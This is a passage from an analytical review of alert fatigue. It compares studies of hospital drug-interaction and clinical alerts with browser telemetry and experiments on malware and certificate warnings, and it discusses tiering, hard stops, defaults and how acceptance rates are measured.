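Second-tier alerts are more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other, or 11% according to a summary slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*. The slide attributes the difference to less alert fatigue, since fewer alerts interrupted doctors at the hospital with tiers. That may be right, but the comparison was not randomized, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. At the other hospital, doctors also accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often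 as second-tier ones, so some of them distinguished between the two even without tiers.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later moved in the opposite direction. In May 2015 it replaced its own record system, which had strong tiers, with a commercial one in which every interaction alert interrupted the doctor and none was a hard stop. In the outpatient clinics, acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for medium ones.

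The new software also had many more rules, and it gave about 11 interruptive interaction alerts per 100 orders instead of two. Acceptance fell even for drug pairs that were in both systems, so any trivial alerts among the additions can't explain the whole decline. For example, doctors accepted 31.7% of the old system's alerts about ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, and warfarin, a blood thinner, but 17.9% of the new system's.

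Multiplying the number of alerts by the acceptance rate shows that doctors changed about six per 1,000 orders under the old system and seven under the new one. Under the new system, however, they had to deal with more than five times as many alert windows, and they let through dangerous combinations that the old system had blocked.

In March 2016 the hospital switched off the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. This small recovery may count against overload as the cause of the earlier collapse, but the test was fairly mild. Doctors were also getting alerts about allergies, doses and duplicate drugs, so the total number of medication alerts fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders.

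The new software also changed how the alerts worked. The old system showed an alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug and required a response to each one. The new system showed all the alerts together when the doctor signed the orders, after most of the work was done, and let the doctor dismiss them all with one click. These changes and the loss of tiers happened on the same day, so the hospital's figures can't show how much each contributed.

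In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged in 2024 at a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat diseases. The software used three types of alert. A "reminder" only informed the doctor, a "warning" required the doctor to revise the prescription or give a reason, and a "mandatory" alert required a revision. The share of flagged prescriptions that never went out was 1% for reminders, 54% for warnings and 97% for mandatory alerts.

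The differences are large, but the levels also covered different errors, and doctors acted on some errors much more often than others. They held back 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency but fewer than 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. A single rule, on the dose of a nasal spray for children, produced 37% of all the prescriptions held back. The software's rules defined what counted as an error, so the study can't show how many of these changes helped a patient.

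### Removing alerts

A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested whether doctors would prescribe fewer dangerous drug combinations if they saw alerts only for those combinations. Doctors and pharmacists had first judged which interactions matter in intensive care. Counting only those interactions lowered the number of potential interactions in records from 13 units from 70 to 31 per 1,000 doses given.

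Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues describe the plan for the trial in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts as a control and switches to the new alerts at a randomly chosen time. Researchers can then compare each unit with its own past and with units that have not yet switched.

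The trial included 9,887 patients between September 2018 and September 2019. They received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses with the new alerts and 35.6 without. The rate was 26% lower with the new alerts, but only 12% lower (confidence interval 5% to 18%) after the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients.

Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the trial introduced them in the other four. The 12% therefore combines the effect of removing some alerts with the effect of introducing them. Medical Xpress (2024), which published the university hospital's announcement, also reported better monitoring and shorter stays in intensive care. The researchers published their lists of high-risk and low-risk combinations so that other units wouldn't have to repeat the work.

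In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore took the simpler step of turning off every drug interaction alert that its database vendor rated as intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The researchers looked separately at orders that set off only one alert, so they could be sure which alert a doctor was responding to.

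| Orders with a single interaction alert | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Alerts accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but the number of cancelled orders fell by more than half. The researchers didn't measure how many of the cancellations that no longer happened would have protected a patient, so it's unclear whether the drop was harmful.

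The higher rate may not reflect any change in behavior either. The hospital couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier data. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced almost exactly these figures. Removing the least accepted alerts raises the average acceptance rate even if doctors respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. To find out whether doctors have become more attentive, a hospital has to compare their responses to the same alerts before and after the change, as the Boston hospital could.

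Bayview's staff had also hoped that having fewer interaction alerts would lead doctors to pay more attention to other kinds. But acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. These results are evidence against overload as the main reason for overrides at Bayview, though doctors were still getting alerts on 16% of orders.

Removing an alert can also show that it had an effect. For *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed physicians and dentists at Gunma University Hospital in Japan. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed drugs, 81% thought there were too many alerts and 55% said they sometimes dismissed one without reading it. The hospital then removed two alerts that respondents particularly disliked. One flagged drugs classed as "powerful". The other warned that the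 hospital would be paid less for a prescription of seven or more drugs, a government measure against overprescribing.

Removing the two alerts spared doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month. Prescriptions for powerful drugs didn't jump, and their share began to decline slightly. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs, however, rose by about half a percentage point, more than chance would easily explain. The researchers saw no harm to patients from the change. But they tracked only the prescriptions the two alerts had covered, so they couldn't tell whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which was the purpose of the change.

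### Blocking a dangerous combination

Patients who take warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine reported that Brian Strom, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, considered this one of the very few drug interactions that clearly matter. His team tested a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

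The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this nearly hard stop alert or to the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Between August 2006 and February 2007, clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the nearly hard stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the existing procedure group.

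The university's ethics board then stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and none came to harm.

If clinicians facing the block had responded like the comparison group, they would have given the desired response about 26 times instead of 111. The block therefore changed about 85 decisions and delayed treatment in four cases, or about one delay for every 21 changes. The block was worthwhile if the other changes prevented enough serious bleeding, but a trial with 342 alerts is far too small to show whether they did.

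The ten-minute rule also counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed, so some or all of the four delays were probably among the 111 successes. Acceptance rates have the same weakness whenever the alert might be wrong. This matters most for hard stops, because they also stop doctors who have good reasons to proceed.

The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving some patients without it would be unethical. After the trial, the two hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call to discuss the prescription. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, which is sometimes justified, for instance for people with HIV.

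### Requiring a click, a reason or a password

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports another trial by Strom's team, run over an overlapping period with a milder alert. The team assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, a combination that can also cause bleeding. One group got a custom alert that required a response, and the other got the passive alert that came with the software.

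Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the custom alerts and 28% of the passive ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial can't exclude a moderate effect in either direction. Still, demanding a response didn't have nearly as large an effect as the nearly hard stop. The two trials involved different drugs and different comparison groups, but the contrast suggests that requiring a click changes little if the doctor can then continue as before.

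This seems to conflict with the laboratory experiments, in which making people retype a publisher's name stopped many of them from installing fake software. Most people in those experiments learned something new from reading the text, and it was something they would want to act on. Many doctors already know that combining warfarin with painkillers is risky, so making them acknowledge it gives them no new reason to stop.

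At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wants to override an alert and prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs must contact a hospital pharmacist for a password, which changes daily, and then select a reason. This is a hard stop because the doctor needs the pharmacist to proceed. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) analyzed a year of these alerts in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

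The log contained 1,449 alerts, but many were repeats for the same doctor, patient and drugs. Some doctors, for example, clicked "cancel" thinking this would dismiss the alert, found that it had cancelled the order, and started again. After the researchers merged the repeats, 170 decisions remained. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 of them (35%) and entered a password to go ahead in 111 (65%).

A doctor who has asked for a password has noticed the alert, so inattention can't explain these overrides. Nasuhara and colleagues infer that the doctors knew about the contraindication and decided to prescribe anyway. The doctors may have been right, because the most common pair was a statin with a fibrate, two kinds of drug that affect blood fats, and doctors may consider the risk acceptable for some patients. The records showed no injuries from the 111 overrides, but with so few cases the true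 rate of injury could be almost 3%.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many doctors would have cancelled without the password. The hospital also didn't record whether the pharmacist discussed the interaction with the doctor or simply gave out the password. The required reasons were uninformative because doctors almost always chose "others".

The quality of the listed reasons may be part of the problem. Wright and colleagues found 177 different override reasons at ten American sites, with three to 100 at each. Many sites offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions. A doctor who has to search a long list for a reason that fits will be tempted to pick whatever is nearest.

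Asking clinicians for a reason may influence their decisions more if colleagues will see it. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomized trial of antibiotic prescribing at 47 American primary care practices. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that antibiotics don't help, the software prompted them for a written justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record showed that no justification was given.

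Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from about 23% to 5% of visits with this prompt, and from 24% to 13% in the comparison group, so the prompt reduced it by about seven percentage points. Without a comparison group, the whole 18-point fall would have seemed to be the prompt's effect, which is a reason for caution about the before-and-after figures from Boston, Baltimore and Gunma. The decision was also easier to change than many hospital decisions, because a patient with a cold is no worse off without an antibiotic.

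### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on the design of medication alerts. They excluded hard stops because they wanted to know how prescribers respond when free to choose. None of the common variations on the pop-up window (tiering, buttons for quick corrections and required override reasons) appeared to raise acceptance. The only change that did was matching alerts to people's roles, mainly by sending some alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the doctor.

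Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs using 22 studies that had searched patients' charts for changes made after the alert. Doctors accepted an average of 39% of the advice from pop-ups that interrupted them, and 62% of the advice that came by other routes. But only seven of the studies covered other routes, and four of those involved pharmacists. The studies also came from different hospitals and covered different drugs, which may explain part of the gap.

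Measured acceptance rates can depend as much on how researchers count as on the alert's design. Three studies counted acceptance in two ways. Acceptance was 26%, 40% and 18% when researchers counted only clicks in the alert window, but 41%, 66% and 47% when they also counted later changes in the chart. Under the second method, a doctor who dismisses the alert but lowers the dose an hour later can count as accepting it. That doctor might have lowered the dose anyway, so the higher figures probably overstate the alert's effect.

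Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that doctors in Leuven accepted 79% of the recommendations pharmacists made after reviewing overrides. These doctors had already dismissed the computer's warning about the same prescription, so they were evidently willing to reconsider.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists succeed because they are more polite than a pop-up, doctors are used to consulting them, and they filter out irrelevant alerts. The Leuven figures suggest that filtering is very important. Pharmacists there let about 97% of the overrides they reviewed pass without comment, so a doctor who heard from one had good reason to think the problem was real. A pharmacist may also recommend something easier than cancelling the drug, such as an extra test.

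Filtering takes time that hospitals may not provide. In the Shanghai hospital, a prescription with a written reason went to a pharmacist only if one was online, and the software released it if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed about 1% of the flagged prescriptions, and about a fifth of those reviews timed out. Doctors accepted 160 of the pharmacists' 220 objections (73%). Tang and colleagues' figures resemble the Leuven result, but on too small a scale to affect most prescriptions.

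### Replacing a pop-up with a default

Some alerts ask the doctor to add an order rather than reconsider a decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a health system in Rochester, New York, introduced a pop-up that told staff to order infection precautions, such as isolation, for patients with possible symptoms. It appeared as soon as someone opened the patient's record, about 8,200 times a week, but only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right precautions, according to *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert*.

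The hospital's first fix made matters worse. Staff who weren't caring for the patient could now click "Not on Care Team", but the alert came back the next time they opened the record. The hospital then required two symptoms instead of one to trigger the alert. The number of alerts fell, but so did the share of patients with precautions, from 23% to 14%, as usually happens with a higher threshold.

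Finally, the hospital removed the pop-up everywhere except its outpatient clinics. When a doctor ordered a COVID-19 test and marked the patient as having symptoms, the software now added the precautions to the order automatically. The share of patients with precautions rose to 61%, while the number of pop-ups fell to about 1,450 a week. On average, doctors went from ordering precautions 20 minutes after the test to ordering them about a minute before it.

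The study had no comparison group, and the pandemic was changing at the same time, but a jump from 14% to 61% just after the switch is hard to explain otherwise. The new design makes the safe choice the default, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning. This works only when the software can determine the right action, such as adding isolation to an order for a patient with symptoms. It can't choose a substitute for a drug that the patient may need.

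### An alert that may have done harm

In the interviews by Newton and colleagues, some junior doctors said that alert fatigue had contributed to missed doses and to prescriptions for drugs patients were allergic to. They also felt that it left them less time and patience for the people they treated. Unlike interviews, a randomized trial can establish whether alerts cause such problems.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial, with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms of its own, so doctors often miss it. Many hospitals had already introduced alerts for it, assuming that doctors who knew about the injury would give better care.

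The software detected the injury from blood tests and randomly assigned each patient to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor or other clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. Clicking to agree or disagree with the diagnosis silenced the alert for that clinician for 48 hours. The pop-up offered a set of tests but didn't recommend a treatment.

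The alert slightly changed what doctors did. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group, ordered urine tests for 17.0% and 14.9%, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% and 63%. These changes didn't help patients overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury. The trial was large enough to show that a reduction of more than about 7% in this risk is unlikely.

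At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients (15.6%) died in the alert group and 33 (8.6%) died in the usual-care group. If the alert caused the difference, it led to about 27 deaths.

Several facts make it hard to dismiss this result as chance. A difference in deaths this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. The researchers planned the comparison between hospitals before they switched on the alert at either of these two. Similar patients at these hospitals had a death rate of 8.6% two years earlier, the same as the usual-care group, so an unusually low rate in that group does not explain the difference. Adjusting for differences between the patients weakened the effect but did not remove it. An earlier trial of kidney alerts at another hospital also found slightly more deaths with the alert (7.7% against 7.1%), although that difference could easily have arisen by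 chance.

There are also good reasons to doubt the difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. The researchers had planned to look at each hospital, and chose this grouping only after seeing the data. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so someone who looks for a pattern afterwards has a good chance of finding one. The planned test for differences among all six gave only borderline evidence (p = 0.05).

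Across the whole trial, 8.9% of patients died in each group. The higher death rate with alerts at the two non-teaching hospitals was therefore offset by a lower one at the four teaching hospitals, where about 7.9% of the alert group died, compared with 9.0% of the usual-care group. If the harm at the non-teaching hospitals was real, the alert might also have saved lives at the teaching hospitals. Chance could explain both differences, because when a trial finds no overall effect, splitting the results in two will usually make one part look better and the other worse.

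The researchers couldn't find a mechanism either. They had suspected that doctors gave too much fluid, but differences in fluids did not explain the deaths. Neither did differences in drugs or visits from kidney specialists. They tested for alert fatigue by looking at the number of other alerts doctors received, but that did not explain the deaths either. They suggest the alert may have distracted doctors from more important care or pushed them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards that catch the resulting mistakes.

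Wilson and colleagues treat the link between the alerts and the deaths as a hypothesis for further research and warn against blaming the hospitals' non-teaching status, which seems right. The result is too uncertain to show that kidney alerts kill people, but strong enough that a hospital shouldn't assume they are harmless. The trial's ethics boards had made that assumption when they allowed the researchers to enroll patients without consent.

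Other studies of kidney alerts have had mixed results. In a British randomized trial covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die. In a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients, deaths fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, but other improvements in care could explain the drop. Some British programs combined the alert with a list of specific treatment steps. Wilson and colleagues consider the lack of such advice a weakness of their alert and argue against alerts that only inform the doctor of a kidney injury.

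### Results by design

| Design | Effect on decisions | Effect on patients | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiering (Paterno and colleagues) | Doctors accepted 29% of second-tier alerts with tiers and 10% without; hospitals not randomized | No data | No data |
| Alerts only for high-risk combinations (Bakker and colleagues) | 12% fewer high-risk combinations in a randomized trial | Shorter stays in intensive care | No data |
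| Removing intermediate alerts (Bayview) | Acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, perhaps only because the mix of alerts changed | No data | Fewer cancelled orders |
| Removing non-critical alerts (Takizawa and colleagues) | Little change | No harm seen | Slightly more prescriptions of seven or more drugs |
| Nearly hard stop (Strom's team) | Desired responses of 57.2% against 13.5% in a randomized trial | Too few cases to tell | Delayed treatment for four patients |
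| Required response (Strom and colleagues) | No improvement over a passive alert in a randomized trial | No data | An extra interruption |
| Password from a pharmacist (Nasuhara and colleagues) | Doctors cancelled 35% of orders; no comparison group | No injuries recorded after 111 overrides | Extra work for doctors and pharmacists |
| Written justification in the record (Meeker and colleagues) | Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing about seven points lower in a randomized trial | Fewer needless antibiotics | Extra writing |
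| Advice by other routes, mainly through pharmacists (Hussain and colleagues) | Doctors accepted 62% of the advice, against 39% from pop-ups; different hospitals | No data | Takes pharmacists' time |
| Automatic order instead of a pop-up (Rochester) | Correct precautions rose from 23% to 61%; no comparison group | No data on infections | Over 80% fewer pop-ups |
| Kidney-injury alert (Wilson and colleagues) | Slightly more fluids, tests and recorded diagnoses in a randomized trial | No overall benefit | More deaths at two hospitals, possibly by chance |

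## Browser records and field experiments: when people heed security warnings

Browser makers can count how people respond to millions of warnings, and they can show different designs to randomly chosen users whose own data is at risk. Their records show that people heed some warnings far more often than doctors heed drug alerts.

### What malware and certificate warnings signal

Google's Safe Browsing service keeps a list of websites that spread malicious software (malware) or imitate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). Chrome and Firefox check each page against the list and show a full-page warning if it matches. Akhawe and Felt (Felt worked at Google) describe the false alarm rate as negligible. Almost everyone who bypasses one of these warnings is therefore making a mistake, so the ideal clickthrough rate is close to zero.

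A certificate warning is about the connection rather than the site, and the browser usually can't tell an attack from a harmless fault. Felt and colleagues mention warnings set off by alleged attacks on Facebook users in Syria and by attacks on users of Google and GitHub in China. But an expired certificate or a Wi-Fi network's login page can set off the same warning. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning because of configuration errors.

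Nobody knows what share of certificate warnings are caused by real attacks. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt say only that they believe false alarms are much more common. Herley makes the stronger claim that practically all certificate warnings are false alarms.

### Early laboratory studies

For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong told 60 people they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay, using their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them an email that appeared to come from the shop, with a link to an imitation login page. All but two participants clicked at least one link.

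None of the 20 people who saw Firefox's interruptive warning entered their details, but nine of the 20 in the group with Internet Explorer's interruptive warning did. Internet Explorer also had a passive warning, a small box that offered no choices. Nine of the ten people in that group gave away their details, as did nine of the ten in a group with no warning. The box could take five seconds to appear, and if the person was already typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten missed it at least once for this reason.

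Internet Explorer's interruptive phishing warning looked much like its certificate warning, which people had often seen on sites they trusted. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they recognized the warning, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. One said that it "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore". False certificate alarms had apparently made people less likely to heed a much more accurate warning. But participants used the browser they already had, so differences between the users may explain part of the gap.

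The warning's design kept some people off the site even when they didn't understand it. Two participants never read the warning. They closed it, went back to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times, before concluding that the website was broken.

*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) studied certificate warnings. According to Akhawe and Felt's summary, 100 people had to look up information on the websites of their bank and a university library. Firefox 3's warning took several steps to bypass, and 55% of its users proceeded to the bank's site and 60% to the library's. With Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, between 90% and 100% proceeded. Cranor, who worked on both studies, told SC Magazine that warnings were "not an effective way of addressing computer security" because people neither read nor understand them.

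### Why people may take more risks in a laboratory

When other researchers repeated the certificate experiment with a more representative group, 80% of the Firefox users proceeded to their bank. But more than 40% of participants said in the exit survey that the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 57 participants saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank. Overall, 53% went ahead, compared with only 36% of those who used their own passwords rather than playing a role.

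Asking people what they would do can understate how often they continue past warnings. Fewer than half of the 409 people in an online survey by Sunshine and colleagues said they would continue past a certificate warning, but most of the people in the laboratory did.

### Twenty-five million warnings in normal use

In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox using telemetry, the usage statistics that browsers send to their makers if users agree. They counted only warnings that users could bypass.

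| Warning | Clickthrough rate in Firefox | Clickthrough rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings. People overrode them much less often than doctors override drug-interaction alerts (55% to 98%), but the two groups' situations are very different. Malware warnings are almost always true, and a person who turns back from a website usually loses little. Browser warnings are also much rarer. Felt and colleagues later found that most Chrome users see at most one certificate warning a month, while a typical clinician in the New York study received about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

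The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain. It comes from only 10,976 warnings, all in pre-release versions of the browser, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome. It also depends on which warnings are counted. Akhawe and Felt counted only those that filled the tab, because users may never notice a warning in a small frame, a part of the page that loads content from elsewhere. When they included warnings in frames, the rate was only 4.3%.

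For malware, some of the difference between the browsers comes from what triggers a warning. If a respectable news site loads an advertisement from a listed address, Chrome blocks the whole page and shows a warning, while Firefox silently blocks the advertisement. Chrome users therefore see more warnings about sites they trust.

### Why Chrome users bypassed more certificate warnings

Chrome's certificate warning took one click to bypass and Firefox's took three, but this difference may not explain the 37-point gap in bypass rates. Chrome users also bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, even though those warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85% of people who reached the last step of Firefox's certificate warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users make a single decision when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely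 change it.

A randomized experiment, reported by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, supports this. In August 2013, the researchers showed Chrome users one of seven certificate warnings and recorded 130,754 responses. One design copied Firefox's warning except for its last step. Of the people who took the first step to bypass this design, 98% also took the second. A second click adds no information, unlike retyping a publisher's name in the laboratory experiments.

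The copied Firefox design lowered the clickthrough rate from 67.9% to 56.1%, which accounts for 12 points of the gap. The researchers estimated that Firefox's last step could account for another eight. Adding pictures had almost no effect. The rate was 68.9% with a drawing of a staring policeman, slightly higher than without it, although the team had expected the drawing to make people more cautious. A drawing of a criminal lowered the rate by just over a point.

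Firefox also saved a user's decision to bypass a warning, while Chrome showed the warning again. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate but visits a second such site nine times, bypassing any warning that appears. For the same behavior, Firefox would record two warnings and one override, a rate of 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and nine overrides, a rate of 90%.

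Finally, Chrome blocked all access to some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed. If users would have heeded those warnings anyway, excluding them from the count raised Chrome's clickthrough rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points.

### Evidence that people pay attention

Chrome users bypassed 81.8% of warnings about certificates from an unknown issuer, 62.8% of those where the name on the certificate didn't match the site, and 57.4% of those for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take these differences as a sign that people read the explanation, which Chrome put in the main text. The rates could instead differ because unknown issuers are more common on unimportant sites, where people care less about the risk.

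The researchers reject that alternative because Firefox users confirmed between 78% and 88% of exceptions, whatever the error. But Firefox described the error only in the last step, after people had clicked twice to proceed. Anyone deterred by the importance of the site would probably have left by then, so the Firefox data can't rule out the alternative.

The timing data suggest that many people read little of the warning before deciding. Among people who bypassed a certificate warning in Chrome, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Among those who left, it took 3.5 seconds to reach the same share. People responded fastest to the most common error, an unknown issuer. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but someone who visits the same misconfigured site every day would also recognize the warning and click quickly, and might be right to.

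Few people looked for more information. Chrome users clicked the "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. But Firefox users who reached the last step unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent in 21% of cases, so some of those who went ahead had evidently thought about how far to trust the site.

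### Technical skill and familiar websites

People with more technical skill may heed warnings less. Akhawe and Felt had no direct measure of skill, so they treated the use of Linux and pre-release browsers as rough signs of it. Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Malware rarely targets Linux, but Linux doesn't protect users from typing a password into a fake site. With Chrome's malware warning, however, Windows users had the higher bypass rate (23.5%, compared with 13.9% for Linux users).

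Familiarity with a site also makes people more willing to bypass a warning about it. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analyzed 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014. Users bypassed 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of warnings about other sites. In a separate survey, people said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably wrong.

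A user who has visited a site safely before has less reason to dismiss a warning about it than a doctor has to override a drug-interaction alert when the patient has already tolerated both drugs. Attackers can infect a reputable site overnight, and the warning is based on a more recent check than the user's last visit.

Information from other sources can make people more careful. In February 2013, an attack on an advertising network led to malware warnings on YouTube and ABC News. News outlets reported the problem and told people to heed the warnings, and Chrome's daily clickthrough rate fell from 15% to 8%. It returned to 15% when the warnings disappeared from those sites. Almuhimedi and colleagues can't be sure that the news coverage caused the drop, but a user who distrusts a warning would want that kind of independent confirmation.

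### The Chrome redesign

Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the certificate warning that Google introduced in 2014, and to turn back if they didn't. They reported how often people turned back as the adherence rate, which is the share of warnings that people heed.

The researchers used the bright button and partly hidden link described earlier to make turning back the obvious choice. They call this approach opinionated design. They tested it for a month on users of pre-release software, with about 4,500 warnings in each group.

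| Text | Visual design | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new visual design added another 26. The researchers changed the buttons and layout and hid the link all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. After Google released the gray version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% about four months later, so novelty doesn't explain much of the improvement.

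The attempt to improve understanding largely failed. The team collected 7,537 answers to short surveys that showed people the text of warnings from different browsers. In one question, people chose whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email, which is the correct answer, or give the computer malware. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% for the old Chrome text, but guessing would have produced 50%.

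People also overestimated what an attacker could see. When the warning was about Facebook, 75% of those who read the new text thought their bank statements and the documents on their computer were at risk too. Respondents did rate an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, which is sensible because banks seldom misconfigure their certificates. They did so with every browser's text, so the new wording was not the reason.

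Design therefore changed what people did without much improving their understanding of the danger. That is useful if turning back is nearly always right, but less so if people need to distinguish true warnings from false ones, because a bright button encourages them to turn back in both cases. Some people may also have missed the "Advanced" link and thought they had to turn back. Felt and colleagues found no complaints about this in Chrome's help center, but people who give up on a website may not complain.

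The team also wanted to protect the credibility of Chrome's malware warnings, so they kept the red background for those and gave the less reliable certificate warning a gray one. Chrome now tiers its download warnings in a similar way, with two levels of warning for suspect files that differ in icon, color and text (Google, 2024).

### Removing false alarms

Chrome originally stored a user's decision to bypass a certificate warning only until the browser restarted, because that was easy to program. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned users to this policy or to one that stored the decision for between one day and three months. They also measured a "regret rate", which is how often users who had bypassed a warning turned back when it reappeared after the browser had discarded their decision.

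| How long Chrome remembered an override | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until restart | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Google chose to store overrides for one week as a compromise. Storing them longer spares people more warnings, but it gives an attacker more time if the override was a mistake. To limit that risk, Chrome deletes the override as soon as it receives a valid certificate from the site, as it might when someone leaves an airport's network and connects from home.

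The higher adherence rate doesn't necessarily mean that people became more attentive. Under the old policy, users heeded about 56 of every 100 warnings and overrode 44. If the one-week policy only removed 20 repeated overrides, users would heed 56 of the remaining 80, or 70%. That matches the result even if no one responded differently to any warning. The acceptance rate at Johns Hopkins Bayview may have risen for the same reason when the hospital removed its intermediate alerts. Sparing people needless interruptions is still a benefit, even if it doesn't make them more careful.

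Removing the cause of a false alarm is better than remembering the user's answer to it. Akhawe and Felt calculated that unknown issuers accounted for 56% of certificate warnings in Chrome. These warnings would disappear if browsers verified certificates by comparing observations from different points on the network instead of relying on approved issuers, though mismatched names would still cause false alarms.

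Site owners can also fix their own certificates, and they have a reason to because each warning may drive away visitors. This is one argument for discouraging people from bypassing even false warnings. A user who turns back from a harmless site loses access to it, but the pressure on the owner may spare later visitors the same warning.

Google combined a new warning with this kind of pressure. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, announced that from Chrome 154, planned for October 2026, the browser would ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without an encrypted connection. Google also contacted companies responsible for many of the unencrypted visits and expected them to switch to encrypted connections before the change. In a test by Google (2025), the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Hospitals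 seldom estimate interruptions this carefully before they introduce an alert.

### Warnings that users cannot bypass

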